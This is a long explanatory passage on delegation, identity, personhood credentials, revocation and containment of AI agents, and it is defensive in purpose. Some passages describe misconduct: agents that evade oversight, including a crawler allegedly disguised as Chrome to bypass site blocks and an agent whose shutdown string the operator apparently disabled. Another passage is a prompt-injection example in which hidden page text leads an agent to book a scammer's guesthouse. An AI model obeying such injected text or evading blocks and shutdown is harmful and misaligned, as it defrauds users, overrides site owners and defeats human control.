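A delegation credential proves what Ana permitted, but an agent can misuse that permission while staying within its limits, perhaps because it misunderstands her. Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks in which a simulated customer left important needs unsaid. To pass, a model had to uncover all those needs through conversation and then make the right decision, which was sometimes to buy nothing. The models failed 42.8% of the time, and 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase.

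By these figures, about 23% of all runs ended in a purchase that was wrong or that the model hadn't learned enough to justify. Some of those purchases might have suited the customer by luck. The best models passed 82.2% of their attempts, but the models overall passed only 34.2% of tasks on all three attempts. A credential would not have prevented most of these mistakes, since a television can be within budget and still lack the right features.

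Somebody may also mislead the agent deliberately. Suppose a scammer hides text on a travel page telling AI agents that one Porto guesthouse is the only safe choice this week. Ana's assistant reads it and books the guesthouse for 299 euros. Every check passes because the signatures are genuine, the price is under the cap and the grant covers any hotel in Porto. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model processes its instructions and the pages it visits as the same kind of input, and can confuse the two.

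This is a case of what security researchers have long called the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into using authority it holds for someone else. Surapani and colleagues argue that prompt injection is therefore a way around authorization as well as a flaw in the model. They propose that each time an agent uses a tool, software should check who gave the agent its authority and where the text that prompted the action came from. If an unknown web page prompted the agent to book the guesthouse, the software could stop and ask Ana.

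The hotel can't make the second check, because only the start-up can see what the assistant read. The hotel and Ana can still reduce the damage by keeping permissions narrow. South and colleagues make the same argument for structured limits, which hold even if somebody has tricked the model. But they warn that an attacker could target the earlier step, in which a model turns Ana's words into rules. If that worked, the grant itself would be too broad, and Ana would have to catch the mistake when she reviewed it.

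### One program or one running copy?

Every grant has to name an agent, and the people who write the standards haven't settled what that name should refer to. The OAuth working group discussed this in November 2026 at IETF 127 in San Francisco, in a joint meeting with WIMSE, a group that works on identifying running software. OAuth gives each application that requests access a client identifier. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants questioned the assumptions behind these identifiers, and adds that people haven't always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it.

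This matters little for a calendar service, where every copy does the same job, but more for the start-up's assistant. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that people often treat as one: the trained model, the agent configured from it with its instructions and tools, the process running at a given moment, and the authority someone has delegated. Existing systems can already give each running process its own short-lived certificate.

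If Ana's grant names the program, any of the start-up's thousands of copies could use it, including one that works for somebody else. If it names a single copy, the grant becomes useless when that copy crashes, and she has to sign another. Sub-agents make this harder, since some exist for only a few seconds and Ana never knows about them.

Flanagan argues that how much a site needs to know about an agent depends on why it wants to identify it. A hotel that only wants to send agents a simpler page doesn't need to know which copy of an agent is visiting, while a hotel in a dispute over an expensive booking may need the whole chain from the agent back to whoever sent it. Some sites may need no identity at all, because an agent can prove that it has permission without revealing who gave it.

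The same meeting included an exploratory session called AUDIT, on how to trace what agents do with delegated authority. Flanagan suspects that deciding when to use such mechanisms and how much information to send through them will be at least as hard as building them.

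## Tying agents to people, and the cost to privacy

A site that bans an agent also has to stop it from coming back under another name. If the hotel closes an account for posting fake reviews, the operator can open another within a minute. Ford and Strauss, then computer scientists at MIT, argued that accountability online usually fails because identities are disposable, though people often blame anonymity. A site can still hold someone accountable under a pseudonym that is hard to replace, like Marek's on Wikipedia.

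Reputations fail for the same reason. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the story of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved on to other groups.

Agents make this easier because they cost so little to copy. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can copy a model and register a valid identity for each copy at negligible cost. The copies all share the same model fingerprint, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The paper's design therefore ties each agent to a human owner. But it lets owners identify themselves by existing means such as email, so one person with many email addresses might still pass for many owners.

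### Why somebody has to vouch for identities

John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large open system can't prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many, unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. He was writing about networks in which strangers' computers share work, but the argument also applies to a forum or registry that anyone can join.

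Without an authority, the hotel's forum could set each newcomer a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The weakest honest member's computer, say Ana's old laptop, would have to be able to solve it, so a spammer with 1,000 times that power could open 1,000 accounts. The forum would also have to test everybody at the same moment, or the spammer could solve one puzzle after another and open accounts without limit.

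The forum could instead let members vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs *q* members to vouch for it, a spammer who controls *q* accounts can vouch for any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, even a spammer with one weak computer can get in several times by showing a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 100 honest members and *q* = 5, the spammer can get 20 identities this way.

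To rule all this out, participants would need nearly equal resources, they would have to test all newcomers at the same time, and the number of participants vouching for each newcomer would have to exceed the number of attackers in the system. Douceur concluded that no large system could meet these conditions.

An authority helps only if it also limits how many identities each person gets. A domain registrar, for example, ensures that each domain has only one owner, but it will sell one person a thousand domains.

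### Why newcomers pay for strangers' misconduct

Friedman and Resnick modelled a community whose members meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name. After every round, newcomers replace a share α of the members.

When members can't change their names, they can keep cooperation going by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a member can cheat, keep the gain and return under a new name. The others can't tell this member from a real newcomer, so they have to treat all newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again. In the model, newcomers cooperate while established members sometimes cheat them, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues.

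They proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. The average gain per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of members who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the average is about 0.947, a loss of roughly 5%. Members could spare newcomers by threatening to stop cooperating after any cheating, but then one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation for everyone.

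Dues for newcomers take many forms. Sellers on eBay sent goods to established buyers at once but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear. People trading game cards expected whoever had no reputation to send their card first. A hotel that has had trouble with unknown agents might likewise demand full payment in advance from Ana's assistant, even though neither Ana nor the start-up has done anything wrong.

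The model may understate the harm of distrusting newcomers, because some leave instead of putting up with it. After an impostor deceived members of a support group for parents of premature babies, members started checking that others were real parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

### What an identity has to cost

A ban deters an abuser who is after money if a new identity costs more than the abuser expects to gain before losing it. Suppose each abusive act brings in *g*, and each time the site has a probability *p* of catching the abuser and closing the account. The abuser can expect to act 1/*p* times, counting the time they are caught, so the cost *C* of an identity has to satisfy

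*C* > *g*/*p*.

The table applies this to an operator who earns 2 euros for each fake hotel review. All the figures are illustrative.

| Chance of being caught, per review | Expected reviews before a ban | Expected income | Result if the account needs a €1 phone number | Result if it needs a €25 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 4 | €8 | €7 profit | €17 loss |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | €20 | €19 profit | €5 loss |
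| 1 in 50 | 50 | €100 | €99 profit | €75 profit |

The site can make abuse unprofitable by making identities more expensive or by catching abusers sooner. An agent that posts slowly and writes well lowers *p*, so the same deposit deters it less. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the account, which used to include wages and may now be only a few cents of computing. It also doesn't apply to people who cause trouble for fun and don't need to profit.

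### Deposits, phone numbers and hardware keys

A refundable deposit costs honest users little as long as the site never bans them by mistake. But somebody has to hold the money and decide who forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick point out that with a plain entry fee nobody has to make that decision, though honest users don't get their money back.

Fees and deposits also hurt poor members more than rich ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a fee hurts a poor member 100 times as much as a rich one. A rich member gains 1 by cheating, so under the example's payoffs, a fee that stops the rich from cheating and rejoining would have to hurt a poor member by more than 100. A poor member can expect to gain only about 10 in total from the community, and so would stay away.

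Many sites ask for something they hope each person has only one of. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual choices aren't scarce enough. Services rent out virtual phone numbers in bulk, and banks and other firms issue virtual payment cards. A hardware key, a small device that plugs into a computer to confirm a login, proves that somebody has the device, but anyone can buy several. A photo of the user holding a driving licence is harder to get in bulk, but AI can fake one, and the photo gives the site far more information than it needs.

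These requirements still raise *C* a little. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. The estimate is very wide, but it shows that people pay to get around such checks.

### Issuing and showing a personhood credential

A personhood credential proves that its holder is one distinct person without revealing which person. Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, set two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to link a person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer share all their information.

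The issuer could be a government office, a company or a community group. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", social events where people turn up in person and each leaves with one pseudonym. Here is how Ana might get a credential from her tax office and use it in a typical design, though the cryptography varies between systems.

1. Ana proves that she is a real person, for example by appearing at the office with her passport. The office checks that it hasn't already given her a credential.
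2. Her phone generates a long secret number and disguises it. The office signs the disguised number and records that Ana has enrolled.
3. Her phone removes the disguise. It now holds the secret number with the office's valid signature, and the office has seen neither.
4. When Ana joins the hotel's forum, her phone combines the secret with the forum's name to calculate a pseudonym. It always gets the same pseudonym for this forum and an unrelated one for any other site.
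5. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum that the pseudonym comes from a properly signed secret but reveals nothing else about the secret.
6. The forum checks the proof and looks up the pseudonym. If it already has an account or a ban, Ana can't open another.

The disguise in the second step is called a blind signature. Friedman and Resnick compare it to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature comes through onto a letter the signer never sees. In a toy example, the office signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Ana's phone wants a signature on 5. It picks a random number, 2, multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The office signs 7 and returns 28. The phone divides by 2 and gets 14, which is what the office would have returned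 for 5. Anyone can check this with the public key, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The office has seen only 7 and 28. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Ana should wait a while before using a new credential. If she joins the forum a minute after leaving the tax office, the office could guess that she is the forum's newest member.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. But a person could then collect a credential from each issuer and open five accounts on a site that accepts five issuers. That is still far fewer than a script could open with email addresses. A corrupt issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on passports or tax numbers would exclude many of them unless they had another way to enrol.

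Ana could use her credential to vouch for her assistant. The hotel would learn that a real person backs the agent, and it could count all of that person's agents together. If she ignored complaints about one agent, the hotel could suspend her pseudonym and refuse her other agents too. Adler and colleagues expect that even a voluntary system would pressure everyone to join, because people would start to wonder why an agent had no one to vouch for it.

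But the hotel wouldn't learn Ana's name, so it couldn't sue her or send her a bill. The credential also can't show that a human is typing. Like someone who passes one of Reddit's human checks, Ana could verify herself and then let an agent post for her.

### World ID for agents

The best-known working system comes from World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. World scans people's irises to give each person a unique proof that they are human, and it built up its system by offering cryptocurrency for scans, according to Snow (2026) in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, a toolkit that lets people delegate their World ID to an agent. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that AgentKit works with x402, Coinbase and Cloudflare's protocol for payments by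 agents.

To link an agent to their World ID, users need a verified ID, World's app and a supported agent, such as OpenClaw or Claude Code, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. They connect their World ID proof through an interface called ToolRouter, generate an access key and link the agent. A site can then confirm that the agent acts for a verified human. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that in October World also released tools for banks that combine checks on live users with verification of agents.

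This could help the hotel limit each person to, say, one discounted booking, however many agents they run. It wouldn't show that Ana approved a particular booking, which is what a delegation credential is for. The access key may also be a weak point, because if it works like most such keys, a thief who copied it could present another agent as Ana's.

Adler and colleagues note that some governments also restricted World's data collection, saying it broke local law, and that some of these restrictions were later lifted. They add that linking a credential to a cryptocurrency can complicate the relationship between issuer and holder. People who enrolled for the money may have little reason to look after the credential.

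### Renting and selling credentials

A one-per-person limit doesn't stop people from lending their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site sets no limit on how often a credential can be used. Workers there would verify accounts with their own credentials, then hand the accounts over to AI systems. Similar businesses already exist. Bots send CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out, to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent, and criminals can buy photos of people holding up their passports. These examples involve weaker checks, so they suggest that a market in personhood credentials is likely but are a poor guide to what a credential would cost.

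Delegation to agents makes it easier for people to lend their identity credentials. The lender doesn't have to give up a phone or a password, because linking a stranger's agent takes the same steps as linking their own. A site's operators can't tell whether the person behind a "human-backed" agent uses it or gets 10 euros a month for linking it.

Issuers can make credentials expire quickly or ask holders to verify themselves again from time to time. This works well against thieves, but someone who willingly lends out a credential can still complete the check. Bans don't deter all lenders either, because someone who never reads hotel forums loses nothing if one bans them.

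Even so, a limit per person makes large-scale abuse harder. An operator who wants 10,000 accounts on one forum would need 10,000 lenders. Today, a script and a supply of virtual phone numbers might be enough. In the condition above, *C* becomes the cost of persuading one more person to lend a credential.

### What agents' requests reveal

The privacy objection is that an identifier shared between sites would let them combine what they know about a person. Websites already track people's browsing, but Flanagan argues that agents' requests can reveal much more, including what people are trying to achieve and what limits they face. In her example, browsing data shows that someone looked at several airlines' sites, while their request to an agent shows that they want a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

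No single party to that booking needs all this information. The airline might need to know about the medical condition, and the hotel might need an arrival time. But if both see the same agent ID, they or a data broker could use it to combine their records. Flanagan worries that information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could make this possible even if nobody sets out to identify its user.

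Mandatory IDs would greatly increase the risk, because people couldn't avoid it by leaving the ID off their agents. A state that ran the registry could see which citizens had sent agents to look for a lawyer, a clinic or a banned newspaper. A company that issued most of the IDs would have similar power, and could also decide whose agents worked. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and that readers might dismiss what people without credentials write. They also cite a proposal by Chinese authorities for a national system linking online activity to legal identities.

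South Korea once required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, and to keep the records until six months after a post was no longer online. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012 because it saw no convincing evidence that abusive posts had fallen substantially, and because the state had less intrusive remedies, such as deleting posts and tracing offenders afterwards. Requiring IDs only for companies' agents would avoid most of the harm to privacy, though abusers could then claim to be private individuals.

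### Separate pseudonyms and one-time tokens

Using a separate pseudonym for each site addresses part of the objection. If Ana's assistant visits a clinic's site and the hotel's, the two sites see unrelated pseudonyms, so they can't link her visits by comparing their lists. The tax office that issued her credential doesn't learn that she visited either site. Each site can still recognise her when she returns, keep a record of her behaviour and enforce a ban.

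But the pseudonyms can't hide what Ana reveals in other ways. The hotel needs a guest's name and probably a card number. If the clinic also has her name, the two records can be linked despite the pseudonyms. Sites can also match network addresses or browser details. And the start-up that runs her assistant sees every request it makes on every site, whatever pseudonym it uses. A stronger credential wouldn't change that. Running the agent on her own computer would help, though the company that hosts the model may still see the text.

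Anonymous tokens reveal less. Suppose an issuer gives each verified person 100 tokens a day. Ana's phone generates 100 random numbers and gets the issuer's blind signature on each. Her assistant spends one token per page, and the site checks that the signature is valid and the token hasn't been spent before. The site can't link the tokens to Ana or to one another, so it can't tell that the same visitor has read two pages. Rescorla and Barnes's proposal for anonymous bots, made at the IETF, has a similar aim.

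Tokens are good at limiting volume. With this allowance, a scraper that wanted a million pages a day would need the tokens of 10,000 people. But tokens can't support bans or reputations, because an abuser's next token looks like anyone else's. A forum that has to exclude troublemakers therefore still needs pseudonyms. Tokens also limit the number of requests, not the harm each one does. An agent could book forty hotel rooms with one token, or with forty if the hotel required one per room, and stay within its daily allowance either way. People can also sell tokens they don't need.

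### Unlinkability or tracing

If nobody can link Ana's pseudonyms to each other or to her, nobody can use them to trace a harmful agent back to her, even with a court order. Any party that can trace her can also watch her, and hackers who break in or a government that demands the records may be able to do the same. No cryptographic design can make the same activity untraceable by anyone but traceable for a good reason, because the mathematics doesn't depend on the reason for tracing.

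Compromises are possible, but they change who has to be trusted. The intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggested, or the registry behind Hadfield and colleagues' licence plates, would still hold the user's name. Splitting the record between two organisations would make abuse harder, since both would have to cooperate to trace anyone. All these systems allow tracing, with rules about who may do it. They don't meet Adler and colleagues' standard, which requires activity to stay unlinkable even if the issuer and the sites work together.

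Unlinkability also weakens deterrence. Suppose the fake reviewer expects to earn 20 euros on each site before a ban, and one credential gives access to 50 sites that can't compare pseudonyms. The credential is then worth up to 1,000 euros, so a rental price of 100 euros wouldn't deter the reviewer. If all 50 sites could see the same pseudonym and shared their bans, the credential might be worth only about 20 euros.

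Friedman and Resnick's scheme allows a middle ground by giving each person one pseudonym per "arena", which can include several sites. If a group of support forums formed one arena, someone expelled from one forum for inventing an illness couldn't start again in another. But the forums could also track each member across the group, and a member banned by mistake from one could lose access to all of them.

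## Revoking permission and containing an agent

A ban takes away an agent's account, but an agent usually has other permissions too, and different people control them.

| Permission | Who can withdraw it | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Account on a platform | The platform | Use other platforms, and read any page that needs no account |
| Place on an allowlist | Whoever keeps the list | Visit sites that use another list or none |
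| Signing key | The operator, by deleting it from its directory | Send unsigned requests |
| Delegation | The user | Use any password or other grant it still holds |
| Registry entry | The operator or the registry | Visit sites that don't consult the registry |

Withdrawing one of these leaves the rest in place. If Ana cancels her trip and withdraws her grant, the start-up's key still works for its other customers, as it should. If a thief has copied the key, the start-up has to replace it, because withdrawing Ana's grant would not stop the thief from using it.

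Revocation is harder to enforce when an agent has passed its permission on to another agent. Suppose Ana revokes the assistant's permission to book a room after it has already given a sub-agent permission to do so. The sub-agent's own grant hasn't expired, so a hotel that checks only that grant will accept the booking. The hotel has to check that every grant in the chain is still valid, back to Ana's.

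An operator can also lose permission without doing anything wrong. Cloudflare removes a bot from its list if the bot's traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or if an attacker takes over the bot's addresses. In the second case, the operator will probably want to be relisted once it has fixed the problem.

### From registration to retirement

A registry can give each entry one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. A registered agent is on record, but sites shouldn't accept it yet, perhaps because the registry is still checking its operator. An active agent has passed the checks. The registry can suspend an active agent while someone investigates a complaint or the operator replaces a stolen key, and reactivate it afterwards. Retirement is permanent. An operator may retire an agent it no longer runs, or the registry may revoke the entry for misconduct, and the record should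 show which happened.

*Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (Li, Cai and Bai, 2026) describes a blockchain registry for agents that share medical data between organisations. Entries can be active, suspended or revoked. The software checks an agent's status whenever it requests access or tries to add to the shared log, so an agent that loses its approval halfway through a task can't add anything more. It also checks that the organisation that issued the credential is still authorised. If a hospital loses that authorisation, all the agents it registered are shut out too. The system has run only in a simulation with three agents, and it controls which agents may take part but doesn't assess the quality of their medical advice.

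A registry should keep an entry after revoking it. If it deletes the entry, a site that looks up the agent can't tell whether the agent lost its approval or never had any. Somebody else might also register the same name and benefit from the old agent's reputation.

The old record also matters in disputes. If Ana and the hotel argue in March about a booking from December, the hotel needs the public key that was valid in December to check the signature. It also needs to know when the key was revoked and, if possible, when the thief stole it, because signatures made between those dates may be the thief's. A thief can backdate a signature, so the hotel should rely on its own log for the time a request arrived.

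Permanent records reduce privacy, especially for a hobbyist whose agent once misbehaved. Li and colleagues limit this loss by putting only an agent's identifier, status, dates, issuer and some fingerprints on the public ledger, and storing the detailed credential elsewhere.

### Cancellation lists and short lifetimes

An issuer can make a revocation take effect in two main ways. It can publish a list of cancelled credentials, which sites then have to check, or it can issue credentials that expire quickly and refuse to renew them.

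A list lets the issuer cancel a credential long before it expires, but a site that last downloaded the list yesterday will miss today's cancellations. The site could get fresher information by checking each credential with the issuer as it arrives, but the issuer would then learn which sites Ana's agent visits. Either way, the site has to decide what to do if the issuer's server doesn't respond. Turning agents away could lock out all of that issuer's honest agents, while letting them in would allow an attacker who blocks the connection to keep using a cancelled credential.

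Short-lived credentials avoid this problem because the expiry time is part of the credential, so the site needs only a clock to check it. But the agent has to keep getting new ones. If the start-up ran 10,000 agents with credentials that lasted five minutes, the issuer would have to sign 2.88 million credentials a day, and any issuer outage longer than five minutes would stop all the agents.

Short credential lifetimes also suit claims that go out of date. Chan and colleagues point out that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become less reliable the longer it runs, so a safety certificate could need an expiry date even if nobody has a reason to revoke it.

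Browsers can check whether a website's certificate has been revoked by looking it up on a list or by asking about that certificate through a service called OCSP. DigiCert, which sells certificates, says browsers often ignore both methods, and a proposal the industry adopted in 2025 described the whole revocation system as unreliable.

A proposal from the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on rules, cuts the maximum lifetime of certificates from 398 days to 47 in stages. According to Helme's *shorter certificates are coming*, the limit dropped to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Since 2023 the forum has also allowed certificates that expire within seven days and don't have to support revocation.

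Suppose a thief steals a website's key at a random moment, and browsers ignore the revocation of its certificate. If the certificate has the maximum lifetime, the thief could use the key for an average of 199 days under the old limit, 100 days under the current limit and about 24 days under the 2029 limit. With a seven-day certificate, the average is three and a half days. The website also has to switch to a new key when it renews the certificate, or the stolen key will work with the new one.

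An agent can book a room in seconds, so even a few days is a long time for a permission to stay valid. Yet some permissions have to last, for example if Ana wants her assistant to wait for a price to fall. Under Mastercard's Verifiable Intent format, a shopper's limits can stay valid for up to 30 days when the agent buys by itself. If Ana changes her mind on the second day, she can't rely on expiry to protect her for the other 28.

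OAuth software commonly combines the two methods. The agent receives an access token that lasts perhaps an hour and a longer-lasting token that it can exchange for new access tokens. If Ana withdraws her consent, the issuer refuses the exchange, and the agent loses access within the hour.

### How much an agent can do before revocation takes effect

The number of harmful actions an agent can take depends on its speed and on three delays:

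*H* = *r* × (*D* + *S* + *C*)

Here *H* is the number of harmful actions and *r* is how many the agent takes per minute. *D* is the time until someone detects the problem and revokes the permission, *S* is the time the revocation takes to spread, and *C* is how long sites then keep using a saved approval.

Suppose a faulty bot edits several wikis that rely on the same registry. It makes twenty edits a minute, English Wikipedia's usual limit, and every edit is harmful. Editors take an hour to notice, the revocation takes ten minutes to spread, and each wiki saves approvals for half an hour. The table shows the effect of halving one term at a time.

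| Change | Calculation | Harmful edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × (60 + 10 + 30) | 2,000 |
| Half the rate | 10 × (60 + 10 + 30) | 1,000 |
| Half the time to detect | 20 × (30 + 10 + 30) | 1,400 |
| Half the time to spread | 20 × (60 + 5 + 30) | 1,900 |
| Half the time approvals stay saved | 20 × (60 + 10 + 15) | 1,700 |

The rate matters most because it multiplies all three delays. A site can also limit the rate before anyone knows something is wrong.

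The longest delay matters most, and it isn't always detection. The sample key directory in the Web Bot Auth draft lets sites keep a copy for a day. If the wikis saved approvals for that long, the bot could make 30,200 harmful edits, and halving the detection time would prevent only 600 of them.

A site can reduce *C* to zero by checking an agent's permission at every action. Surapani and colleagues recommend this over trusting a broad credential from the start of a task. In Li and colleagues' system, a revocation takes effect after one new block on the blockchain plus the wait for the next transaction. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so this would probably take less than a minute there. However, every action has to wait for a check, and no action can go ahead while the registry is down.

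With short-lived credentials, the time left before expiry replaces *S* and *C*. If the bot's credential lasted five minutes, it could make at most 1,300 harmful edits, nearly all of them before anyone noticed. The maximum would be 202,800 with a seven-day credential and about 5.8 million with one that lasted 200 days, like a website certificate today.

Faster revocation does little to limit the damage from a slow agent. If an agent makes one bad edit an hour and nobody notices for 30 days, it will have made 720 bad edits. If revoking its permission then takes 40 minutes, making revocation instant would prevent at most one more.

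The formula also treats every action as equally harmful, so the hotel needs a cap on rooms per booking as well as a speed limit.

### Perplexity's removal from Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare removed Perplexity's crawler from its list of verified bots in August 2025. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Detecting the undeclared crawling took longer than removing the crawler from the list. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe the investigation in their post *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

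Cloudflare first confirmed that the customers' blocks were working against the declared crawlers. It then ran its test on new domains that no search engine had indexed, and concluded that Perplexity was also using a crawler that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this crawler, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared crawler, Perplexity's answers became less specific. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when robots.txt banned it or a page refused it access.

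Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken other people's traffic from BrowserBase, a browser rental company, for Perplexity's, and said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. Perplexity also said that its software visits pages to answer users' questions, and that Cloudflare's systems were "fundamentally inadequate" for telling AI assistants from real threats, according to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*.

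Perplexity may be right that Cloudflare's traffic numbers are too high, since it is hard to tell which customer is behind a rented browser. But this doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe pages on the test domains. If it fetched them through BrowserBase, Cloudflare's main complaint could still be correct even if its numbers were far too high. Perplexity's point about users partly justifies ignoring robots.txt, because Cloudflare's staff had asked about those pages, but it is a much weaker justification for accessing a site that had blocked Perplexity outright.

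Removal from the list affected only the declared crawler, because the undeclared one had never been on it. To stop the undeclared crawler, Cloudflare added that crawler's characteristics to a rule for blocking AI crawlers. All customers could use the rule, including those on the free plan.

It is unclear whether Perplexity has regained its place. Cloudflare's directory has an entry for Perplexity's user agent that gives an address for its signing keys, and Cloudflare's documentation uses Perplexity-User as an example of an AI assistant. But the documentation also still mentions Google Bard, a name Google dropped in 2024, so its examples may be old. Known Agents' *What is PerplexityBot?* reports that PerplexityBot obeyed robots.txt 98.7% of the time as of 31 October 2026. This is good evidence about the declared crawler, but Cloudflare complained about visits that didn't use the crawler's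 name.

To detect such problems earlier, Cloudflare announced in October 2026 that it would keep checking verified bots after approving them (*Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, 2026). The system records whether a bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down when a site replies "Too Many Requests". Cloudflare will use these records to give each bot a "trust band", which it will publish. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, adds that customers will later be able to choose how low a bot's band may fall before they treat it differently, though Cloudflare hasn't set a date.

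Trust bands should give Cloudflare a milder penalty than removal, which would help with bots that misbehave through carelessness. They cover only verified bots, so they wouldn't by themselves catch a crawler that uses a false name.

### Who can stop the program

Chan and colleagues argue that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do. That depends on whether the agent can do the same thing somewhere else.

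Suppose the start-up's agent malfunctions and begins booking rooms at 200 hotels, 20 of which check a shared registry. Revoking the agent's permission in the registry protects those 20, but the agent can continue at the other 180, possibly fast enough that the total number of unwanted bookings doesn't fall. If every booking needs a card payment, the card company can stop nearly all of them by refusing the agent's payments, including at hotels that don't check the registry. Revocation therefore contains an agent better when the agent depends on a service that is hard to replace than when it needs only one website out of thousands to accept it.

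In either case, the program is still running. The operator can usually stop it most easily. The start-up can shut down one customer's copy or all of them, cancel the passwords and keys they hold, and turn off any schedule that would restart them. It also has records showing which copy is at fault. But its staff may not know about the problem, or may be asleep when it starts. A dishonest operator won't want to stop the agent.

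The company that provides the model, often its developer, can stop answering requests from the start-up's account. The agent's software would still be running, but it would have no model to choose its next step. This would also cut off Ana and every other customer of the start-up, unless the provider could tell the customers apart. The start-up might then switch to another provider, or download a model and run it itself, in which case the model's developer couldn't switch it off.

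Editors posted a shutdown string to TomWikiAssist that was in effect the model provider's off switch, until the operator apparently disabled it. An off switch that the operator can remove protects people much better against accidents than against an operator who wants the agent to keep running.

A hosting company can turn off the machine it rents to the operator or cut its network connection. This works whichever model the agent uses, but it also stops anything else on that machine, and the company will probably want evidence before it cuts off a paying customer. The operator may be able to move the agent to another host.

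Ana can't stop the start-up's program, but she can withdraw the permission she gave it, change any password she has shared and freeze her card. If she runs the agent on her own laptop, she can turn it off. Nobody else is well placed to stop it. Her internet provider could disconnect her, but that would cut off her whole household.

Chan and colleagues note that many hosting companies and operators already monitor the AI systems they run, but may not see those systems' effects elsewhere. If one company's agent passes malicious instructions to another company's agent, the first company won't see what the second agent does with them. No intermediary can monitor an agent that someone runs locally.

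### Detecting and undoing harm

Chan and colleagues propose several tools to fill these gaps. Their paper is a research agenda, so they describe what the tools might do but do not test them.

One way to contain agents is to give them a separate route into a website, called an agent channel. If malicious text were spreading from agent to agent, a hotel could close this channel and keep taking bookings from people, without working out which agents were affected. Closing it wouldn't stop agents that use the ordinary site. The hotel could attract agents to the channel with simpler pages and higher limits. Chan and colleagues think websites may need to offer such incentives soon, because agents will have less reason to switch once they can use ordinary pages easily.

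An oversight layer on the operator's or user's side checks what an agent is about to do and lets a person or a trusted automated system refuse the action or give the agent more information. The start-up could use one to hold any booking of more than two rooms until Ana approves it. This would prevent the harm, while revocation only limits how long it continues. Frequent alerts could cause prompt fatigue, and automated reviewers cost money to run. An operator that earns a commission on bookings might also be reluctant to give customers an easy way to refuse them.

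Incident reports would help with agents that nobody else can monitor. The hotel could report its forty suspicious bookings to a body that collects such reports, and other agents could report their own dealings with the agent at fault. This could shorten *D* in the exposure formula, especially if the agent had done a little damage on each of many sites. The body would need a way to filter out false reports, which AI systems can now write convincingly and in large numbers. It would also need the power to act. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025, some organisations collected reports about AI incidents, but none of these reporting systems committed a government or the industry to respond. If the agent was anonymous, the hotel might have little to report beyond the damage.

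Rollbacks undo what an agent has already done. Banks can reverse fraudulent payments, and Wikipedia's editors can revert bad edits. Rollbacks are useful even if only one website offers them, unlike agent IDs, which other parties must recognise.

Some actions are much harder to reverse. The hotel can cancel the forty bookings, but it can't bring back the guests it turned away while the rooms seemed full. Nobody can take back private information once a stranger has read it, or undo an injury caused by a robot under an agent's control. For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest preventing the action or compensating the victim instead.

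Businesses may resist rollbacks because rollbacks make sales less certain. Easy rollbacks could also make people careless. A start-up, for example, has less reason to supervise its agents if hotels bear the cost of cancelled bookings. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with users paying a premium or part of the cost of each rollback. A user whose agent often needed rollbacks would then have a reason to watch it more closely or stop using it.

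## Finding and tracing agents that do not identify themselves

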